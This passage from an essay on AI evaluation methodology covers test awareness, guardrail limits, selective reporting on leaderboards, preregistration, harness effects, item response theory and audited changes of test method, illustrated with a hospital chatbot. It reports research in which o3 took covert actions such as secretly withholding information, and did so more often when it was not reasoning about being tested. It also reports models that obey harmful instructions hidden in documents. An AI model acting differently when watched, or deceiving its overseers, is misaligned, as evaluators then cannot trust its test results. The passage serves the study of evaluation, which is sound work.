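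A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise, or may behave the same either way. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, therefore treats recognising a test and changing behaviour as separate things to measure. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports an experiment on changes in behaviour, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed speculation about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. At least for this older model, thinking about tests improved its behaviour, so an ordinary test would have made it look safer than it was.

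A model's reasoning does not always show that it has recognised a test. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while signals inside the model suggested unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to those internal signals and to versions of a model in which the developer has suppressed test awareness. Companies would have to build secure facilities and share more than they usually do. Without this access, evaluators may be unable to reach a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often remarked that it was being tested.

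Tailored evaluations can also be gamed. A model may recognize a hospital's 300 scripted emergencies as a test as easily as it would any benchmark. Real messages from patients, with their misspellings and missing details, probably contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, and a shadow period with live messages provides fewer still.

### A proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, proved in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that decide which requests an AI system will process. Vassilev adapted Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. He treats the guardrails as a checker that tries to verify statements about prompts, and shows that every such checker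 has a true statement it can't verify. A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts.

The conclusion assumes that guardrails let through whatever they can't show to be unacceptable. A system that refused every request would withstand every attack, but nobody could use it. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding a prompt that gets past the guardrails or estimate how hard the search would be.

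Evaluators use a checklist to examine a system before release, not to screen requests. The proof therefore applies to checklists only if someone treats a pass as a guarantee about every possible prompt, including those chosen by an adversary searching for what the checklist missed. People do want that guarantee from a public chatbot that must never help anyone build a weapon. The hospital group's claim that its chatbot misses at most one in 100 urgent messages is not such a guarantee, because it concerns the messages that patients normally send.

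Even with the extra premise, the proof would support continued testing after release rather than tailored evaluations, whose lists of test cases are also finite. NIST reports that Vassilev recommends continued testing for guardrails, in which red teams keep looking for new weaknesses, developers keep fixing them, and organisations prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

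### Choosing the setup that gives the wanted answer

A vendor can't train for questions that a hospital hasn't yet written, but whoever chooses the questions, prompts and scoring can still report only the setup with the best result. This risk grows quickly with the number of setups tried.

If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing any one setup, and an evaluator tries ten independent setups, the system has about a 40% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

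The best of several scores is inflated too, for the same reason as the maximum in NIST's measurement trees. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in one run. If ten runs are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. A chatbot that answers 80% of questions correctly in the long run has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points on a 200-question test, so the best of ten such tests would average about 84%.

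| Setups tried | Chance that the unsafe system passes at least one | Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.2 |

Real setups overlap, which makes the effect smaller. But the calculation covers only luck, and setups can also differ systematically. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of extreme answers. Some produced strong anchoring, some none and some the opposite effect, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion with a defensible design.

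Vaccaro also explains why this is a greater danger in AI than elsewhere. Psychologists have many choices in how they design a study, but recruiting people for another version takes time and money. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and metrics leave fewer choices. An evaluator who designs prompts and scoring for AI agents has many choices, and trying another version may take seconds and cost pennies.

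### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting involves Chatbot Arena, a shared leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh and colleagues studied two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested several versions of a model privately and published only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

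To see what this could achieve, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated private testing, but the paper gives two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

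LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It objected that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. In its analysis, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped.

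The overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that keeps the higher score is exploiting random variation between identical models. The size of the advantage depends on the number of votes. A gain of 11 points from the best of 50 implies a standard error of about five points, while the margins in the experiment with identical copies imply about 11, probably because those copies had received fewer votes. With a standard error of about 11 points, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 20 points.

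LMArena is right that choosing a truly better version is not cheating. But Goodhart's law can still apply if "better" means only more attractive to Arena voters. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform on long, consequential tasks.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. A leaderboard can correct a lucky score this way because it keeps collecting votes, but a hospital that evaluates a chatbot once and publishes the result cannot.

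Selective reporting also occurs on Chatbot Arena, which applies one procedure to every model, so it is not unique to tailored evaluations, though these offer more to select from. An organisation that evaluates its own product can probably game a flexible evaluation without safeguards more easily than a fixed one, because doing so requires no training and leaves little trace. A public fixed test is easier to game when someone else will evaluate the developer's model, because the developer can prepare for it. The remedies therefore have to restrict different people in each case.

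### Plans registered before testing

To register a plan, an evaluator deposits a dated copy somewhere they can't alter it. The plan states the questions, prompts, scoring and pass mark before anyone sees the results. *Evaluation Cards* checks for a public, timestamped plan that was made before the evaluation was built. If the questions are confidential, an evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, registered a follow-up plan this way and disclosed that earlier results had influenced it.

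Registration works well in medicine because a trial's data don't exist yet when researchers register. But someone evaluating an AI model can run it in secret, find a setup that gives the result they want, and then register that setup. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models researchers tried beforehand, but they could lie.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a plan and then running it on the next suitable model that any of several companies releases, because nobody can tune a setup to a model that doesn't exist yet. They tried 11 setups on 20 models in two tasks where there was no real effect to find. One task was detecting AI-written text in reviews from 2020. About 73% of the setups that produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next (17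 of 23 in one task and 32 of 44 in the other). In their own registered test, six of seven setups failed to produce the false result again. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

Luck probably accounts for much of this success. In the other task, a model judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and a setup counted as manipulated if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases. Coin tosses would do that about 31% of the time, so about 69% of purely lucky results would fail to repeat. Rerunning a setup is a good way to expose luck, but the experiment provides less evidence about setups with a strong, lasting bias.

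A hospital that wants to evaluate one product can't switch to the next model, but it could register its plan before the vendor delivers the final version. That would take staff time, and it would delay the launch if the plan came late. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that researchers who register their plans report more stress and longer projects, although on the whole they recommend the practice.

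### Changes specified in advance

A rigid plan can waste effort when early results show that something is wrong. Drug regulators allow for this in adaptive trials, in which researchers may alter the design while the trial is running. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the body that harmonises drug regulation internationally, says such trials have high potential to speed up drug development without lowering standards. The changes must be "pre-specified modifications" based on an interim analysis, according to EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. For example, researchers might plan to drop a dose if it has shown no benefit by the halfway point.

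The hospital group could write similar rules. It might test 150 urgent cases first, stop if the chatbot misses any, and otherwise continue to 300. If two pharmacists disagree on more than 10% of the first 100 routine answers, they would rewrite the scoring criteria once and mark every answer again. This would let them correct a bad criterion, but not change one because the chatbot is failing. They would have to justify any change outside these rules openly.

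Planned changes also need statistical care. If evaluators look at the results halfway and again at the end, and accept a 5% risk of a false positive each time, their overall risk is about 8%. They need a stricter standard at each look to keep it at 5%. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies complained to the European regulator that justifying an adaptive design seems to take more effort than justifying an ordinary one. The extra work would be a greater burden for a hospital with two pharmacists than for a drug company, so the hospital should probably limit itself to one or two planned changes.

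### Reporting every setup tried

If evaluators report all ten setups, readers can make the correction themselves. They could demand a stricter standard, under which an unsafe system has a 0.5% chance of passing each setup, so that its chance of passing at least one stays near 5%. Requiring a pass on all ten would be too strict, because a safe system with a 95% chance of passing each would fail at least one about 40% of the time.

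Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, to three for instance. Companies would then have to reveal something about products they may never release, and some might test less. LMArena's policy has been to publish results only for publicly available models.

A leaderboard can enforce full reporting because every test runs on its site. A vendor that tests on its own computers can leave runs out, and nobody else will know unless an outsider keeps the log. Reporting is far from complete even where honesty is not in doubt. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) found that only 13% of the documents it examined stated how hard the developer had tried to get the best performance from the model.

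### Fresh tasks from a fixed specification

Evaluators can also keep a fixed description of what they want to test and generate new tasks from it each time. Even a developer who knows the description can't memorise the questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested three leading models on newly generated problems and found fewer signs of memorisation than on existing benchmarks.

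Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, applies this idea to behaviour such as flattery or sabotage. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain, a researcher writes a configuration file called a seed, which describes the behaviour and sets options such as the length of the conversations. The tool then works in four stages:

1. A language model studies the description and any example conversations.
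2. It invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. It plays the user, and any software tools, in conversations with the model under test.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

Each run of Bloom produces different scenarios, so Anthropic tells users to cite the seed with every result. To validate it, the researchers secretly instructed models to show ten odd behaviors, and Bloom distinguished these models from normal ones for nine of the ten. For the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself about as often. The best judge model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 on 40 conversations.

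Evaluators still choose the seed, and their choice can affect the result. The researchers ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when judging, then repeated the ranking with different settings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples but only 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased, while the other three changed places. A company could try several seeds and publish the most flattering result. To prevent this, it would have to register the seed and let someone else generate the scenarios after the model was finished.

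Fresh scenarios don't stop a model from recognising a test. Gupta and colleagues found high rates of evaluation awareness in newer Claude models. *Benchmark Contamination* distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private set of questions addresses only one of them. Bloom is also less suitable for checking whether an answer is correct, and correctness matters most for a medicines chatbot.

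The hospital group could use the principle without the tool. Its registered specification might call for 300 urgent cases, ten for each of 30 warning signs, with a third of the cases vague or misspelt. Pharmacists from another hospital would write the cases after the vendor had delivered the final version. The vendor could train its model to handle all 30 warning signs, but that would improve the chatbot rather than game the test. The pharmacists would have to write 300 new cases for every major update. If the chatbot then did worse, the group would need to find out whether the chatbot had got worse or the new cases were harder.

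## Whether results can be compared when tests differ

Readers may be unsure whether the system or the test has changed, even when two results come from the same benchmark, because companies run benchmarks in different ways.

### One benchmark, many versions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks. The researcher who proposed third-party auditors in May 2026 also compared how three companies had run it. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It averaged five trials for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, then returned to five for Mythos and Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks from o3-mini until it retired the benchmark and, where it gave details, averaged four trials. Google averaged ten trials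 for Gemini 3, apparently on the full set.

Some of these differences hardly matter. If a model solves 80% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 must lie between 76.3% and 80.9%, depending on how it does on the other 23. The actual difference is probably much smaller. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, leaving out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on Epoch AI's computers changes GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Extra trials make a score steadier without raising or lowering it on average. For a model that solves 80% of the tasks, random variation between runs adds a standard error of at most 0.8 points with five trials and 0.4 with 25.

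The harness matters far more. Epoch AI found that switching it changed scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these figures as percentage points and describes a chart with scores from about 55% to 72%.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives examples from older models. GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with a harness called SWE-Agent and 33.2% with another called Agentless. DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% with Epoch AI's tools, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. R1 was therefore 24 points ahead of GPT-4o when both used Agentless, but someone who compared GPT-4o's Agentless score with R1's score from Epoch AI's tools would have thought the two models equally good at repairing software.

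Scores can also depend on which company hosts the model, because several may host the same open model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted errors as failures in this experiment. A low score from a bad host reflects the service its customers would get, but it is a poor measure of the model itself.

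These differences affect safety decisions too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common procedure in which a developer compares a new model with an earlier one that it judged safe to release. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it poses no greater risk. But a weak harness could make a more capable new model score lower than the earlier one, and the developer would then skip the more expensive tests.

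### The limits of a common harness

The obvious remedy is to run every model the same way. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* (2026) did this for the leading models in September 2026, and the top seven all scored between 95% and 97%. The comparison was fair, but by then it was no longer very useful, and Vals AI has archived the benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. A score of 97% therefore suggests that their deliberately strict estimate was too high or that models had seen the answers.

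A common harness also favors some models, because developers train their models to work better with some harnesses than others. Epoch AI therefore also publishes results from Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. When Epoch AI upgraded its standard harness in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default chart. Euro NCAP similarly marks crash ratings from different eras as incomparable.

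### Putting different questions on one scale

Even under identical conditions, two systems may have answered different questions. Examiners have long had this problem with students who sit different papers. Their main tool is item response theory, which uses one set of results to estimate both how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are. In a common version, the probability that a system gets an item right is

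P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

For example, let a = 1 for every item. System A gets 73% on items of difficulty 0. Since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, its ability is 1. System B gets 50% on items of difficulty 1.5, so its ability is 1.5. B is the stronger system despite its lower score. The formula predicts that if they swapped tests, A would get 38% and B 82%.

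The example assumes the difficulties are known, but the formula alone doesn't determine them. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. If two hospital groups test different chatbots on entirely different questions, each can build a scale, but nobody can tell how far apart the two zeros are.

Shared questions, or anchor items, solve this problem. If both groups include the same 20 questions, and their average difficulty is 0.2 on the first group's scale and −0.6 on the second's, the gap of 0.8 must come from the scales because the questions are identical. Adding 0.8 to every result on the second scale makes the two comparable, so a chatbot with an ability of 0.5 on the second scale has an ability of 1.3 on the first. If the anchors are also more spread out on one scale, the evaluators have to stretch the other to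 match. Statisticians call this linking. It also works with shared systems, for example if several chatbots take both tests.

Linking gives wrong results if the anchors' apparent difficulty changes between tests. Suppose developers train their systems on five of the 20 shared questions before the second group runs its test, making each of the five look two units easier. The anchors' average difficulty drops by a further 0.5, so the evaluators add 1.3 instead of 0.8. Every system on the second test then scores 0.5 too high, an error equal to the difference between A and B.

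### Choosing the next question

Once evaluators know how hard the items are, they can give each system different ones. In adaptive testing, a program starts with a rough estimate of a system's ability, picks the item that will reveal most about a system at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. It measures what an item will reveal by its Fisher information:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item provides the most information when P is 50%, so the best item is one the system is as likely to get right as wrong. With a = 1, such an item provides 0.25 units of information, while one that is three units too easy provides about 0.045. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so a hundred well-chosen items give a standard error of about 0.2, and a hundred of the easy ones give about 0.47.

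Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tried this on language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). They estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then used the method on six other models at many stages of training. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. The table shows how many places off the predictions were on average.

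| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, percentage correct | Random questions, estimated ability | Adaptive questions, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With ten questions, the full method halved the error, but with 500 it made little difference. On MMLU, it gave more valid and steadier results than random sampling while using one-fiftieth as many questions. It also picked fewer mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set, because a question with a wrong answer key usually does a poor job of separating stronger models from weaker ones.

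However, the difficulty estimates go out of date. Every item that none of the 102 models solved gets the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't separate newer models that solve some of these items. Hofmann and colleagues advise updating the estimates regularly, which at today's pace of progress probably means every few months.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same approach to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts ranked ten models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.91. On HarmBench, however, random prompts did as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random questions were enough for a correlation of 0.90, which the adaptive method had not reached after 3,000.

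Six prompts can't show how often a model gives dangerous help, so using so few is most useful to a developer that wants to track many versions of a model without running the full test on each. When easy comparison across models matters more than efficiency, Spagliardi and colleagues recommend picking one informative subset of prompts and giving it to every model.

### Epoch AI's index of capabilities

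The same formula can link whole benchmarks if each one counts as a single item with its own difficulty and slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores were available, but enough models had taken several of the benchmarks to connect them.

Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, the public counterpart of the index in the dispute over perplexity limits. By December 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

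Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare directly, as an example in Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on Epoch's index should gain about 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a company could truthfully advertise either figure for the same improvement.

The index corrects for how hard a benchmark is, but not for how a company ran it. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from public leaderboards and developers' reports. When it has several scores for a model on one benchmark, from different reasoning settings or hosts, it uses the highest. If a better harness raises a model's score from 50% to 61%, the formula counts the gain as greater ability, equal to about two index points on ARC-AGI and more than five on WeirdML. The model's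 other scores reduce the effect of this error, unless the developer's harness raises all of them too.

Errors in benchmarks can also distort the links between them. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers had errors. Epoch AI now rescales those scores, so a model that scored 40% counts as having solved about 70% of the valid problems. It treats the corrected version as a separate benchmark and uses only that version's scores for models tested on both.

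The index also assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability. The researchers who devised the method accept that this is false, but wanted to see how well the simplest version works. That version predicted most scores fairly well, though Claude models were again an exception, scoring higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one with images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refit the model before it could calculate a score for that field, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

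Using the same method doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Anthropic's internal version of the index mostly uses the company's own benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of the work, too few results connect the internal and public data for anyone to compare the two sets of scores directly.

The Rosetta Stone paper compared its scores with METR's time horizons as an outside check. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The linked scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that combining tests adds information. The current index uses METR's results as an input, so repeating the check today would be partly circular.

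### METR's new set of tasks

METR had to solve a comparability problem in January 2026, when it changed the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
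| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. Among models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131. These changes would matter little to a buyer who only wanted the better model, but they would matter more to a government forecasting when agents will manage month-long projects. Some of the change may be chance, since the margins of error are wide. GPT-5's new horizon could plausibly be from 117 to 480 minutes.

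METR changed its harness at the same time as its tasks, which could have made the two effects impossible to separate. It therefore ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old harness, but METR concluded that the harness accounted for a relatively small share of the overall change. Other evaluators could do a similar check with little extra effort. For example, a hospital group that replaces its test cases could run its current chatbot on both sets before it tests the next version.

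Evaluators can test an old system on the new cases only while it is still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others and some would have needed major changes to the harness. A hospital's vendor may also retire a model before anyone has retested it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed version 1.1 as current in August 2026, though METR had revised some of the numbers. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), modelling choices matter more as models approach the top of the task set. METR (2026) also notes that it has never defined very precisely which population of tasks the set represents, so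 different reasonable extrapolations can give quite different trends.

### Why local safety criteria are hard to link

Linking works reasonably well for capability tests because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Hospitals' safety criteria may have much less in common. One group's test might mostly check whether a chatbot recognises emergencies, and another's whether it explains children's doses clearly in Polish. Both groups could include the same 20 questions about storing tablets and use them to link their scores, but a chatbot that is good at recognising emergencies may be poor at Polish, so a buyer could not tell from the result which product is safer. NIST's caution against comparing index scores across its ARIA examples, which differed in both application and task, also applies here.

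Even a single safety benchmark may combine several qualities. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a model can refuse direct requests for harmful help and still obey harmful instructions hidden in a document. They also reduced graded judgements to safe or unsafe to fit their formula. This discards how serious each failure was, which a hospital could not accept.

Anchor items can also fail, less obviously, when the wording is identical but the marking standard differs, because they are then no longer the same items. Both groups might ask what a patient should do about a missed dose, but have pharmacists mark the reply against different leaflets. If one leaflet tells patients to ring the pharmacy and the other tells them to skip the dose, the same reply can be right in one hospital and wrong in the other.

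The formula also cannot estimate ability from perfect results alone, which are what a hospital hopes for. When a chatbot refers all 300 urgent cases correctly, a higher ability always fits the data slightly better, so the estimate depends on assumptions the analyst adds.

Estimating the difficulty of 300 cases, let alone their discrimination, also requires results from far more than the two or three chatbots a hospital group may test. Hofmann and colleagues had results from 102 models.

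### A common core beside the local test

Hospitals could make their results partly comparable without a statistical model. Each would ask the same core questions, with the same settings and marking rules, and add questions tailored to its own patients. The correct answers to the core questions wouldn't depend on local leaflets. Each hospital would still test the finished product on them, because connecting the product to the leaflets may also change how it answers questions that don't depend on them.

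Scores on the shared core and on each hospital's own test should stay separate. Suppose chatbot A gets 88% on the core and 60% on the first hospital's own test, while chatbot B gets 84% on the core and 75% on the second hospital's. A third hospital can compare 88% with 84%, but not 60% with 75%, because the first hospital may have written harder cases. Averaging each chatbot's two scores would put B ahead, possibly only because the second hospital's test was easier.

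A buyer would not learn much from a very small core. With 100 questions and scores of 90% and 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ten points, as large as the difference itself. To reliably measure a five-point difference between products that score around 85%, analysts would need well over 400 questions, though fewer if they compare the two products question by question. If pharmacists have to mark every answer, the core could cost as much as the tailored part.

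Statistical selection could shorten the core. Spagliardi and colleagues found small, fixed subsets that reproduced the rankings of several full benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, 38 prompts gave a correlation of 0.95 with the full benchmark. But their method selects items on which models disagree and discards those that nearly every model handles safely, which may be the most important items for a hospital. If every current chatbot tells a patient with a swollen throat to call an ambulance, the question does not help rank them, but the hospital needs to know if next year's version stops giving that advice. A sensible core would therefore keep essential cases, whatever their statistical value, and use statistical selection only for the rest.

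The organisers would also have to replace questions as they leak, while keeping scores comparable with those from earlier years. They could replace a quarter of the core questions each year and use the rest as anchors to link the scores, after checking that none of the anchors had suddenly become easier relative to the others.

A common core is a modest but worthwhile remedy. Buyers can use it to compare products on what hospitals have in common, while each hospital still relies on its local test to decide whether to launch. It doesn't help a buyer whose main concern lies outside the core, such as advice in a minority language, unless hospitals with the same concern agree on a second shared set.

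### Flagging scores that disagree

A shared set of questions still produces misleading comparisons if evaluators run it differently and don't report the differences. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a case in which researchers found conflicting MMLU scores for the same Llama model and eventually traced the conflict to different evaluation harnesses. IBM and its partners have since built a shared format for evaluation results and a public database that keeps both records when two conflict.

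*Evaluation Cards* adds an automatic warning to this kind of record. Its comparability signal compares reports of the same model on the same benchmark and metric. If the scores differ by more than 5%, it flags them and lists any recorded differences in how the evaluators ran the test, such as the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output.

The researchers applied the system to 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so nobody can check whether different evaluators agree. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of results (52%) differed by more than the threshold, but the share was only 7.2% among all model–benchmark pairs with reports from more than one party.

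The signal can often show that two scores disagree but not why. About 96.5% of results, counted by model, benchmark and metric, lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. On 180 pairs that both developers and third parties had reported, developers gave none of these settings, while third parties gave 16.6% of them on average.

A uniform 5% threshold is also too crude because it doesn't account for the size of the test. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, Epoch AI saw one model's scores range from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. The threshold would flag two scores that far apart even if the setup hadn't changed. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 questions, a two-point gap would be far too large to be due to chance, but the threshold would miss it. A better rule would compare each gap with the test's margin of error, which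 evaluators could calculate if reports gave the number of questions and trials.

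## How a change of method can be justified and audited

If evaluators keep good records, readers can see that a test changed between two results. Readers still need to know whether someone changed it to correct a fault or to get a better score. The same doubt can arise within a single evaluation, for example when the hospital group's pharmacists decide halfway through that 40 of their questions are unfair.

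### Good reasons and a bad one

Some tests stop being useful because they no longer separate the strongest models. The July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators of leading models to watch for this saturation, which SWE-bench Verified had reached by September. Other tests have to be dropped because their questions have leaked into training data, or because they turn out to be invalid, like the airline tasks that rewarded an agent for doing nothing. Tests may also need to change when a system's use changes. A hospital group that opens its chatbot to parents, for example, needs questions about children's doses.

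Whether these are good reasons depends on what the test is for. A saturated test is no use for choosing between leading models, but a hospital may still want every new version of its chatbot to pass it.

An unwelcome result is a bad reason to change a method. People hardly ever give this reason or need to, because an unwelcome result makes them look for faults in the test, and most tests have some. Suppose pharmacists mark a chatbot's 500 answers, wrongly failing ten and wrongly passing ten, so that the total score is still correct. If the vendor disputes only the failures, the pharmacists will re-mark the ten wrongly failed answers as passes. The score will rise by two percentage points and become less accurate, even though every correction was justified.

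An evaluator with an honest reason for changing the method therefore still has to apply that reason to the whole test, including the questions the system passed. It helps to ask whether anyone would have proposed the change if the result had gone the other way.

### What a justification needs

To justify changing the method, the evaluator first needs a reason that holds whatever the result. For example, the evaluation may rely on a leaflet that the hospital replaced on 1 February. Calling a question unfair is a sufficient reason only after the evaluator has defined unfairness and found every question that fits the definition, preferably without having seen the scores.

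The evaluator should then run the old and new methods on the same system, as METR did when it changed both its tasks and its harness. Without this comparison, a higher score could mean either a better system or an easier test. The comparison is worth doing even if the old test was faulty, because the difference between the two scores shows how much the change of method affected the result.

A fault in a test also casts doubt on earlier decisions that relied on it. If an evaluator finds an error in an answer key in March, the error was probably already there in January, when a board used the test results to approve a chatbot. The evaluator should say which past conclusions still stand and which need a new test.

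Changes to an evaluation method belong in a dated record. The International Network asks evaluators who refine a test over several rounds to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also recommends numbering versions of the test like software. The first number changes when the evaluator significantly alters the design, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. Readers comparing a score from version 2.0 with one from version 1.4 can then see that the design changed significantly and that the scores may not be directly comparable.

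Finally, someone without a stake in the result should approve the change. In the hospital example, this excludes the vendor and the manager who announced the launch date. The pharmacists have less to gain, but they wrote the questions, so they are not the best judges of whether the questions are fair. Approval matters most for changes that turn a fail into a pass, so a group with little time could reserve outside review for those.

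### The hospital's 40 questions

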